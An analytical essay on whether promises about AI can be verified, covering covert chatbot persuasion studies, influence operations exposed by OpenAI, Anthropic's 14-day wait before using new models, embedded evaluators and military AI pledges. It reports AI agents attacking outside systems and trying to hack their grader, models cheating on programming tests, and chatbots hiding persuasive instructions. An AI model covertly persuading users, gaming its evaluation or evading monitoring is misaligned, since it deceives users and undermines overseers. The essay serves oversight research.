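Usually only the user sees a conversation with a chatbot, and they may not realise that the chatbot is meant to change their mind, whereas a campaign picture is public even when nobody can tell how the party made it.

*Covert persuasion* by AI means an AI system tries to change someone's view without disclosing that it is an AI, or without disclosing this aim. An AI-run forum account that poses as a nurse and argues about hospital funding hides that it is an AI. A chatbot that slips an argument about taxes into a chat about household budgets hides its aim, although its users know it is an AI.

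### Campaigns, states and chatbot companies

Campaigns and states need fake accounts, front organisations or lists of phone numbers to reach the people they want to persuade. A company whose chatbot people already use can reach millions of them by changing a paragraph of the chatbot's instructions. But the company also has more to lose, because it hopes to keep its users for years, whereas a campaign ends on election day.

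Few existing commitments fit covert persuasion well. The code of conduct for the 2024 European elections rules out fake accounts and bots, so it would cover a chatbot posing as a voter. The labelling rule in the German parties' pact of December 2024 applies to AI-made pictures, video and sound, so it doesn't cover written conversations. States that run influence operations usually deny doing so, and a promise to stop would look like an admission.

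AI companies' rules against covert persuasion mostly apply to their customers. OpenAI, for example, closes accounts it finds running covert influence operations. Such rules do not limit what a company may tell its own chatbot to do.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes significant harm or is likely to. A regulator would have trouble showing that a slight change in someone's opinion about a tax had caused them significant harm. The act also requires companies to ensure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, but a chatbot that hid only its aim would comply.

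### How persuasive AI is when people listen

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The debaters moved them by 8.3 points and professional canvassers by 6.9.

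AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. Models limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants could barely tell when a persuader gave them false information, and false claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

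In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign would therefore want to hold its conversations shortly before the vote, which would also leave its rivals little time to discover them.

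*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that seven models, tested on 19,145 people, outperformed standard campaign advertisements. So a campaign could gain a good deal from AI persuasion, but it might not need to hide its use of AI. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (AIhub, 2026) describes two studies in which an AI changed participants' minds even though they all knew they were talking to one.

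Public disapproval gives campaigns more reason to hide their use of AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and Britain to judge such outreach. They report that people judged it more harshly if it tried to persuade, and also if it used AI. If voters punish campaigns that disclose their use of AI, a promise to disclose is harder to keep.

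### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure a persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information.

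After participants had used the platform for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening. The others used the same chatbot without the instruction, and at the end, 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

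The hidden arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point shift is compatible with no effect, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the researchers found a small effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

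This is partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to the platform, which raised the share to 60 per cent. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to mention basic income did not change their views more than the rest, so a passing sentence or two was probably also too weak to persuade many people.

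Covert persuasion may work better on subjects that users raise themselves. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Opinions moved about five times as far as they did in the later test on basic income, and 60 per cent of the effect remained three weeks later. But people don't often ask chatbots about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found elections or voting made up about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026.

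### Why a weak effect helps, and when it doesn't

A promise not to use a capability is easier to keep when the capability has a weak effect, as with the German parties' bots. The small model's first example required a detection rate of 0.11. If the gain from cheating with covert persuasion is a tenth as large, a rate of about 0.011 is enough, so the pledge would hold even if rivals missed almost 99 breaches in 100.

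A company would also risk annoying its customers. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it measurably less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to use it.

But the gain may not be a tenth as large, because the value of a few votes depends on how close the contest is. Suppose a third of voters use one company's chatbot, and it moves 1% of them from one candidate to the other. That changes the margin by two-thirds of a percentage point. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by a much smaller margin in 2000, just 537 votes.

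That calculation probably overstates the danger. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm opinions about it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. They also think an AI company is more likely to push a policy in which it has a stake. A company could do that over several years without an election drawing attention to it. An effect too small to interest a campaign might still be worthwhile if it delayed a law that would be expensive for the company.

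### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. It had 3.8 million members, and the AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Their personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers checked each comment for harmful content before it appeared.

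Reddit's automated spam filters blocked 21 of the 34 accounts used in the experiment, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. But Reddit later said it had not known about the experiment. The filters evidently caught the accounts because they looked like spam, and did not reveal that one group ran them or what that group wanted.

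eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the moderators learned about the experiment because the researchers emailed them. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said the subject was too important not to study. A political campaign would have had no reason to send that email, and the forum might never have found out. Known cases of covert AI persuasion are therefore a poor guide to how common it is.

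Soon after the researchers identified themselves, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It first argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, but later said they would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit considered legal action. No authority comparable to the university could discipline a foreign intelligence service that did the same thing.

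### Catching a company's own chatbot

Crude attempts to steer people through a chatbot are easy to spot. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated topics such as baseball or sinus treatments. A company that wanted to steer users without being caught would avoid anything so conspicuous.

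Outsiders could open test accounts and ask a chatbot the same questions every week. In the basic-income experiment, the chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations. Suppose an honest chatbot would raise it in 1 per cent. In 1,000 test conversations, which are cheap to run, an auditor would expect about 34 mentions from the steered chatbot and 10 from the honest one, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

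But the auditor has to know which subject to look for. An auditor who tracks hundreds of subjects will see some of them shift after every update, often for innocent reasons such as new training data or a change in the news. A company can also slant answers differently for different users. The hidden instruction in the experiment depended on each person's opinion, so the chatbot argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519. An auditor who averaged over everyone would have seen the two slants partly cancel out, and a test account with no history might not have received the instruction.

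Volunteers could share their real conversations so that researchers could compare the answers different kinds of people get. This would be harder to evade than test accounts, but chatbots also adapt to their users for legitimate reasons. An honest chatbot may give a shopkeeper and a nurse different answers about the minimum wage. Even a clear slant doesn't show that anyone at the company intended it.

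Asking a chatbot about its hidden instructions is not a reliable way to uncover them either. In tests by Velez and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 did not disclose its instructions when asked.

A company's internal records could settle many of these questions, because they show who changed the chatbot's instructions, when, and for which users. But the company controls the records, and it could instead train the model to slant its answers, which would leave no instruction to find. Outsiders would need continuing access to the company's work, which evaluators embedded in the company might have.

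Employees might reveal covert persuasion, but very few may know about it, since the three researchers and their software settled the wording of the hidden instruction in two days. A large company would probably need more people to approve such a change, and some of them might object. Training a model to steer users would involve even more staff, so it may be more likely to leak than a hidden instruction, even though it leaves less trace in the instructions.

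Recipients sometimes notice covert AI by themselves. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a site called The Wire by Acutus, which sent automated interview requests under false names. (A super PAC is a group that can spend unlimited sums on American elections.) One recipient became suspicious and passed the email to the head of an AI watchdog, who ran the site's 94 articles through an AI-text detector. It classified 69 per cent as entirely machine-generated. Finding out who was behind the site was harder. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial, and the company did not answer questions before the article appeared.

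### When a provider investigates its customers

A campaign or state that uses a commercial model leaves its requests on the provider's computers. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian.

The Russian operators appeared to control a research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. Its local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region and used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. One recording, of a supposed water company employee in Bolivia, prompted an official denial.

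The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen news outlets. The first article appeared in July 2025, so the operation ran for more than a year before OpenAI exposed it. The operators' social media comments drew little attention.

OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6. It gave the Russian operation a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, whereas few earlier operations had scored above 2 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). Both operations got other people to publish a story, an old method that AI made easier. Neither is evidence that covert conversations with chatbots can change public opinion.

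The Russian operators seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). These reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians ran the institute. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that, in most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to make the campaign material. Similar reports exposed a Chinese operation earlier in the year. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports that described a much larger effort.

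Operators who read these reports will presumably learn to write their own memos. They may also divide the work among providers so that none sees all of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video generators apparently made by other companies. OpenAI had banned the same operation before, which shows how little a ban sets back an operator who can open a new account. Both groups in the October 2026 report had used VPNs, which hide a user's location.

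OpenAI did not attribute either operation to a government agency. The Russian operators showed a strong interest in an organisation that reportedly succeeded the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. If Russia had promised not to run such operations, this evidence would have justified suspicion, but the government could still plausibly have denied responsibility. OpenAI's investigations also cover only its customers, so they cannot show whether the company itself steers users.

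### A model on a private computer

An operator can avoid the provider by running an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and use on their own machines. No company can then see the requests or close the account. Most participants in the basic-income experiment used such a model, DeepSeek V3.2. In a trial before the experiment, one open conversation with it moved opinions about two-thirds as far as one with the commercial model Claude Sonnet 5. An operator who switched to it would therefore lose some persuasive power, but not enough to make switching unattractive.

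The messages still have to reach people, so platforms could look for accounts that share devices or post in suspicious patterns. On Reddit, this kind of filtering removed most of the accounts but did not expose the operation. Platforms can see even less of encrypted private messages, so investigators there depend on recipients who become suspicious and save what they received.

A political party or government could invite inspectors to examine its computers. The inspectors might find a model instructed to pose as a voter, but if they found nothing, the party or government could still be running such a model on a rented machine in another country.

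## AI companies' promises about how they use their own models

An AI company can use a new model internally long before any customer sees it. Copies of the model, running as AI agents, can write training software, run experiments and analyse the results to help develop the company's next model. This work doesn't require sending messages outside the company or using accounts on anyone's platform, so a rival has nothing to examine. The rival may notice only when the company releases a much better model, and even then it can't tell whether the improvement came from the previous model's work or from a person's idea.

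The advantage may be considerable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published findings in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If each model also speeds up work on the next one, a head start of a few weeks could grow.

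### Earlier promises, kept and rewritten

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave the White House voluntary commitments. Sixteen companies had joined by the following summer. Most of the commitments concerned models that the companies release, and included testing them first and finding ways to mark AI-made content. One commitment, about what happens inside the companies, was to protect unreleased model *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

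Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero. But the scores are based on what the companies had made public, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security measures. A zero therefore means that outsiders could not confirm that the company had kept its promise, not that they found it had broken it.

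From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version without that unilateral commitment, arguing that stopping alone while less careful rivals carried on would not make the world safer.

The company revised its promise openly, as the Soviet Union did in 1961 when it announced that it would resume nuclear tests, so nobody needed an inspector to discover the change. The small model of a pledge does not cover open revisions. A company that revises its promise openly gains less than one that cheats in secret, because its rivals can respond at once. But competition was the main thing likely to make a pause expensive, and the company revised its promise when it faced competition. If a company can rewrite a promise at any time, rivals can learn from it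 what the company intends today, but little about what it will do next year. A promise to give three months' notice of any change would be worth more, at least if someone could tell whether the company was already breaking it.

### The September essay and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. His second was what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take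 over the entire internet.

That incident had outside victims, who could notice and complain. An agent that quietly improves a company's training software has none.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

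The response was unusually friendly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all expressed support within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Altman also backed shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Agreeing that everyone should go slower does not constrain a company until someone specifies the pace.

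On 29 September, President Trump brought the companies to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include internal monitoring, reviews by outside evaluators and independent oversight by the company's board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and it states no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

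The accord therefore leaves open Iklé's question of what happens after detection, but it may still be useful. It makes outside evaluation normal for companies to accept, and it mentions future laws or regulations, so the government has not promised to rely on the accord alone.

On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the first layer, internal control, had already failed once at a company promising to rely on it. The report also shows that internal warnings can become public.

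### Fourteen days

Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a possible American law and lists steps that Anthropic would take by itself. In the most specific step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Amodei's waiting period is meant to keep recursive self-improvement from getting out of control. He treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies use models to filter data or make calculations on their chips more efficient, as they have for years. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet do this but may soon be able to, and that no company should let it. The waiting period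 is his way of drawing a line between the two ends. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The law Amodei proposes would be stricter than the rule Anthropic has adopted, and the two differ in more than the number of days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes both passages in full.

| | Anthropic's rule | Amodei's proposed law |
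|---|---|---|
| Length of the wait | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Models covered | Each one that advances the frontier | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" |
| What is forbidden | Research *aimed at* improving future models' capabilities | Any use to *enhance* the capabilities of future frontier models |
| Who can change it | Anthropic | An agency could lengthen the wait |

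Anthropic's rule depends on the purpose of the research, while the proposed law, read literally, depends on its effect. If a safety team used the new model to fix a fault in the training software, and the fix also made the next model more capable, Anthropic would have kept its promise but might have breached the law as worded.

The exceptions to Anthropic's rule are broad. Safety and security teams may use the new model from the first day, and so may anyone whose work isn't research into better models, such as an accountant or a mathematician. Capabilities researchers can keep using the previous model, and the wait doesn't apply to a new model that doesn't advance the frontier. Parekh adds that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. The wait may get longer, but if it is an experiment, Anthropic could also drop it.

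Anthropic also announced at the time that it had postponed the start of *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). These short leads probably also explain why Anthropic did not adopt 60 to 90 days by itself, since that could use up most of a lead with every new model.

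### OpenAI's answer

A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The statement proposes a different kind of limit, on how capable AI may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two want AI companies to agree on such limits. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passed each threshold.

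The statement refers to *perplexity*, ordinarily a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to measure progress. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the statement, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Downes has a point. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman said the limits could rise over time, and a limit does not restrain anyone if the people who set it can raise it whenever they feel ready. It would matter who decides that the safeguards are sufficient.

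A threshold has one advantage over a waiting period, because an evaluator can measure a model's score without asking what anyone meant to do with the model. But the evaluator can only test models the company hands over, so it cannot score one the company has kept secret.

### What a breach would gain

If a new model let researchers work 25 per cent faster, a job that takes 14 days with the old model would take about 11, so a company that secretly broke its promise would save about three days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the company would save a week. With a wait of 75 days, the middle of the range proposed for the law, it would save 15 days in the first case and more than five weeks in the second.

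The temptation is therefore small when each model is only somewhat better than the last. It is greatest when a new model is much better, which is also when waiting would be most useful.

The 14-day promise is easier to believe because Anthropic has little temptation to break it. In the small model, a cheat who is caught loses the benefits of the pact, but Anthropic has no such benefits to lose because no other company has promised it anything in return for waiting. Any penalty for a breach would have to come from elsewhere. Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 2026, and a listed company that makes false statements about something investors care about risks lawsuits. Anthropic could also lose staff.

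Amodei emphasizes recruitment. When new employees say they joined because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practice to fit in, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters. He also objects that Anthropic is at the same time pulling its competitors into a race to build more powerful AI, which Amodei partly concedes. A further problem for the credibility of a promise is that recruits reward what they believe a company does, so the company gets the same reward whether or not it follows a practice they can't check, though some of them can check once they work there.

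### Is a fortnight worth promising?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish critic of the race to build advanced AI, thinks a 14-day wait is so short that it "very nearly makes me speechless". He supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from being unable to stop its AI, and that all progress halts during each wait. The promise would then delay that point by 84 days.

Research would continue with the previous model, so progress would not halt. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) accounts for this, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by about 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, reports that 14-day waits throughout the period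 of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

These estimates come from the same group's model, so they support each other less than they seem to. Lifland also warns that the uncertainty is high. But any plausible version of the calculation gives weeks or months, whereas Amodei hoped in his September essay for an extra year or two to make AI safer.

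The postponed training run may matter even less. In Lifland's model, its effect is only two or three days because the company's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial", but he and Lifland are describing different effects. Six weeks is a long time for a company to hold back its next product, but delaying one training run does little to slow the research behind later ones.

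The best reply to Häggström is that the wait is practice. Amodei calls it a "first small step", and Lifland thinks practising the technique is useful, though he wants much longer waits and, preferably, an immediate pause in AI research. But the practice is useful only if it shows how to check that a company has waited, because a law requiring a wait of 60 or 90 days would have all the same problems, with more at stake.

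Häggström also objects on moral grounds that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Their disagreement depends on how dangerous AI is and what rivals would do next, and better verification could settle only the second question.

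### How anyone could check the wait

An auditor would first need to know when the 14 days began. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the company then trains it further to follow instructions, solve problems and behave well. The company saves copies along the way, and one saved a month before the end may already be better than the company's previous model. If the 14 days began at the end of pretraining, they could be over before the model was ready to use. If they began at the end of the last stage, the company could use an unfinished model for a good deal of research and still truthfully say that it had waited. A sound rule would also cover unfinished copies and specify whether a small later update starts a new wait.

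Dates, at least, are easy to fix in advance. On the day training ends, the company could compute a *digital fingerprint* of the model, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and give it to an outsider. The outsider would learn nothing about how the model works, but the company could not later pass off a different model as the registered one. Like the sensor at the gate of the Soviet missile factory, this narrow check reveals very little confidential information, but it covers only models that the company registers.

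The purpose of the work is harder to establish. Suppose a safety team uses the new model to find out why the old one cheats on programming tests. The answer may make the next model more honest, and it will probably also make it a better programmer. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff, some of them senior capabilities leads, into alignment, security and safeguards, according to Parekh. That should help safety, but it also puts many of the people who know best how to improve a model in teams that may use the new one immediately. An honest company could easily break its promise without anyone deciding to.

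*Access logs* record which user sent which request to which model, and when. They are the most useful evidence, because they could show that no capabilities team had used the new model for 14 days. They could also preserve the requests themselves, so an auditor could judge what a safety team was really doing. But the company runs the machines that keep the logs, and the logs would not record use of a copy of the model on other computers. Anthropic has restricted its most sensitive models to special computing clusters to prevent theft, which also gives an auditor fewer places to search.

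*Compute records* show which chips were busy, for how long and on whose behalf. They are good at revealing a large training run, which occupies many chips for weeks, but much worse at revealing advice. An agent may need only minutes of computing to suggest a better experiment, and the experiment itself could wait until day 15, when the rules would allow it.

An auditor can't read everything, but a sample may be enough. If staff give the new model 10,000 tasks during the wait and 100 of them break the rule, an auditor who reads 200 tasks chosen at random has an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 100. But forbidden tasks are hard to recognise, and if the auditor recognises only one in ten, the chance of catching any falls to about 18 per cent. There can also be false alarms. If one permitted task in a hundred looks like capabilities research, a sample of 200 from an honest company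 also has an 87 per cent chance of containing something suspicious, so the auditor needs to be able to ask the people involved what they were doing.

Those people may also speak up without being asked. Suppose 300 employees know about a breach and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one talks is about 26 per cent. With ten employees it is only 1 per cent, and AI agents let ten people do what used to take many more. Some staff at AI companies do talk, as in the *Times* report on OpenAI's internal warnings, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. Most employees of Biopreparat could not have done either. But an employee at an AI company may stay silent because they hold shares in it or are not sure that what a colleague did was forbidden.

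Lifland instead favours capping the computing power a company may use for AI research. An auditor could check this by counting chip-hours, without judging anyone's intentions, though someone would still have to decide which work counts as research.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve several of these problems. Under Amodei's plan, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to have METR assess its models and safety practices, and Amodei wrote in November that work with embedded evaluators had begun.

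Unlike a visiting inspector, someone who is at the company every week can notice that a team has started using a new model, ask why informally, and compare the answer with the logs. They would also hear about an unregistered model if enough of the staff knew about it. Outside access can reveal problems that a company has missed or left unfixed. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since widened that monitoring.

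Who receives the findings matters a great deal. Amodei's precedent is the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Their detailed findings are mostly confidential, but they go to an agency that can order a bank to change its behaviour. An evaluator under a voluntary arrangement has no such agency to act on its findings. If only the company's managers see them, rivals have no more reason to believe the promise than before. The board is a better recipient, but its members have a duty to the company. Publication reaches everyone, and METR did publish its finding about the pace of Anthropic's progress, but a full account of how a company trains its models would give competitors valuable information.

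The trade-off between transparency and security also applies here. An evaluator with an employee's access sees some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and the same organisation may also work inside a rival. For the 14-day wait, it would probably be enough for the evaluators to state publicly whether they saw the relevant logs and whether they found a breach. A rival would then have to trust the evaluators, which is easier than trusting the company.

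That trust depends on the evaluators' independence. A company that chooses its own evaluators, decides what they may see and can end the arrangement has considerable control over the result, even if it never interferes. An evaluator who hopes to stay has a reason to soften its findings. Anthropic has proposed a law to address some of this. The Decoder reports that the law would require each leading developer to have an independent evaluator with no financial ties to it, and that a rating and assignment system would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. The plan also includes whistleblower protections and civil penalties for false statements. Until such a law exists, a company could end its cooperation, but it would have to do so publicly, and an evaluator's sudden departure would warn outsiders that something might be wrong.

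In his November essay, Amodei proposed requiring all frontier companies to have embedded evaluators. He also wants the government to have the power, under a defined procedure, to block the training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this but expects disputes over judgement calls, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well.

### When a pact between companies looks like a cartel

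A mutual promise would be stronger than Anthropic's unilateral one. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all agreed to wait 60 days, each would lose less by waiting, and each could threaten to stop waiting if another cheated. But companies that agree to hold back a better product, monitor one another and punish cheating are behaving much like the cartels in Green and Porter's model. Competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements, so the monitoring and punishment that would make the pledge credible would also interest prosecutors.

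On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). These statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since each leader could have reached the same view alone. A signed pact that specified a number of days would be much stronger evidence.

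Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Both can be right, because a company can delay its own model or admit evaluators without permission, but may need permission to make its delay conditional on a competitor's.

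It is also reasonable to suspect a cartel. Leading companies could write safety standards that they already meet and newcomers can't afford, or use a joint slowdown to save money while customers wait. The risk depends on the rule. A waiting period that binds only the companies at the frontier gives those behind them time to catch up, so it probably wouldn't protect the leaders. Requiring expensive audits of every company could protect them very well. According to Parekh, Amodei's proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier. That removes part of the objection but leaves open who decides which companies those are.

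A law would deal with most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same statute have not conspired. It would also add the penalty that the White House accord lacks, and a company could no longer change the promise by revising its policy. But an American law would not bind laboratories in China, and Amodei's case against stopping depends on what those laboratories would do.

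## Promises between states about AI

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check whether the other keeps this promise. The equipment and procedures that carry a launch order are among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets, because a rival who understood them might be able to block an order or fake one. Even an inspector inside the command post would learn little from watching the officers about what the software could do without them.

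In the 1980s the Soviet Union secretly built a system of this kind, called Perimeter, to order a retaliatory launch if an American attack had killed the leadership. The Western public first heard of it in the early 1990s, and accounts still differ on how much of the decision it left to the officers on duty.

Human control is also a matter of degree. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and recommends a launch, and the president has ten minutes to decide. If the president orders the launch, the country has kept its promise because a person gave the order, but the president may have had no independent way to check the report.

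The promise is still fairly credible, because leaders have little to gain from breaking it. A leader who let software launch nuclear weapons would give up the greatest power of the office and might start a war by mistake. Leaders who expect to be killed in the first minutes of a war are more tempted to do so, which is why Soviet leaders wanted Perimeter.

### Drones with and without a pilot

Donald Trump and Xi made a broader promise in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). In the same interview he spoke of "major military actions", a phrase that would exclude most drone strikes. He did not mention inspections.

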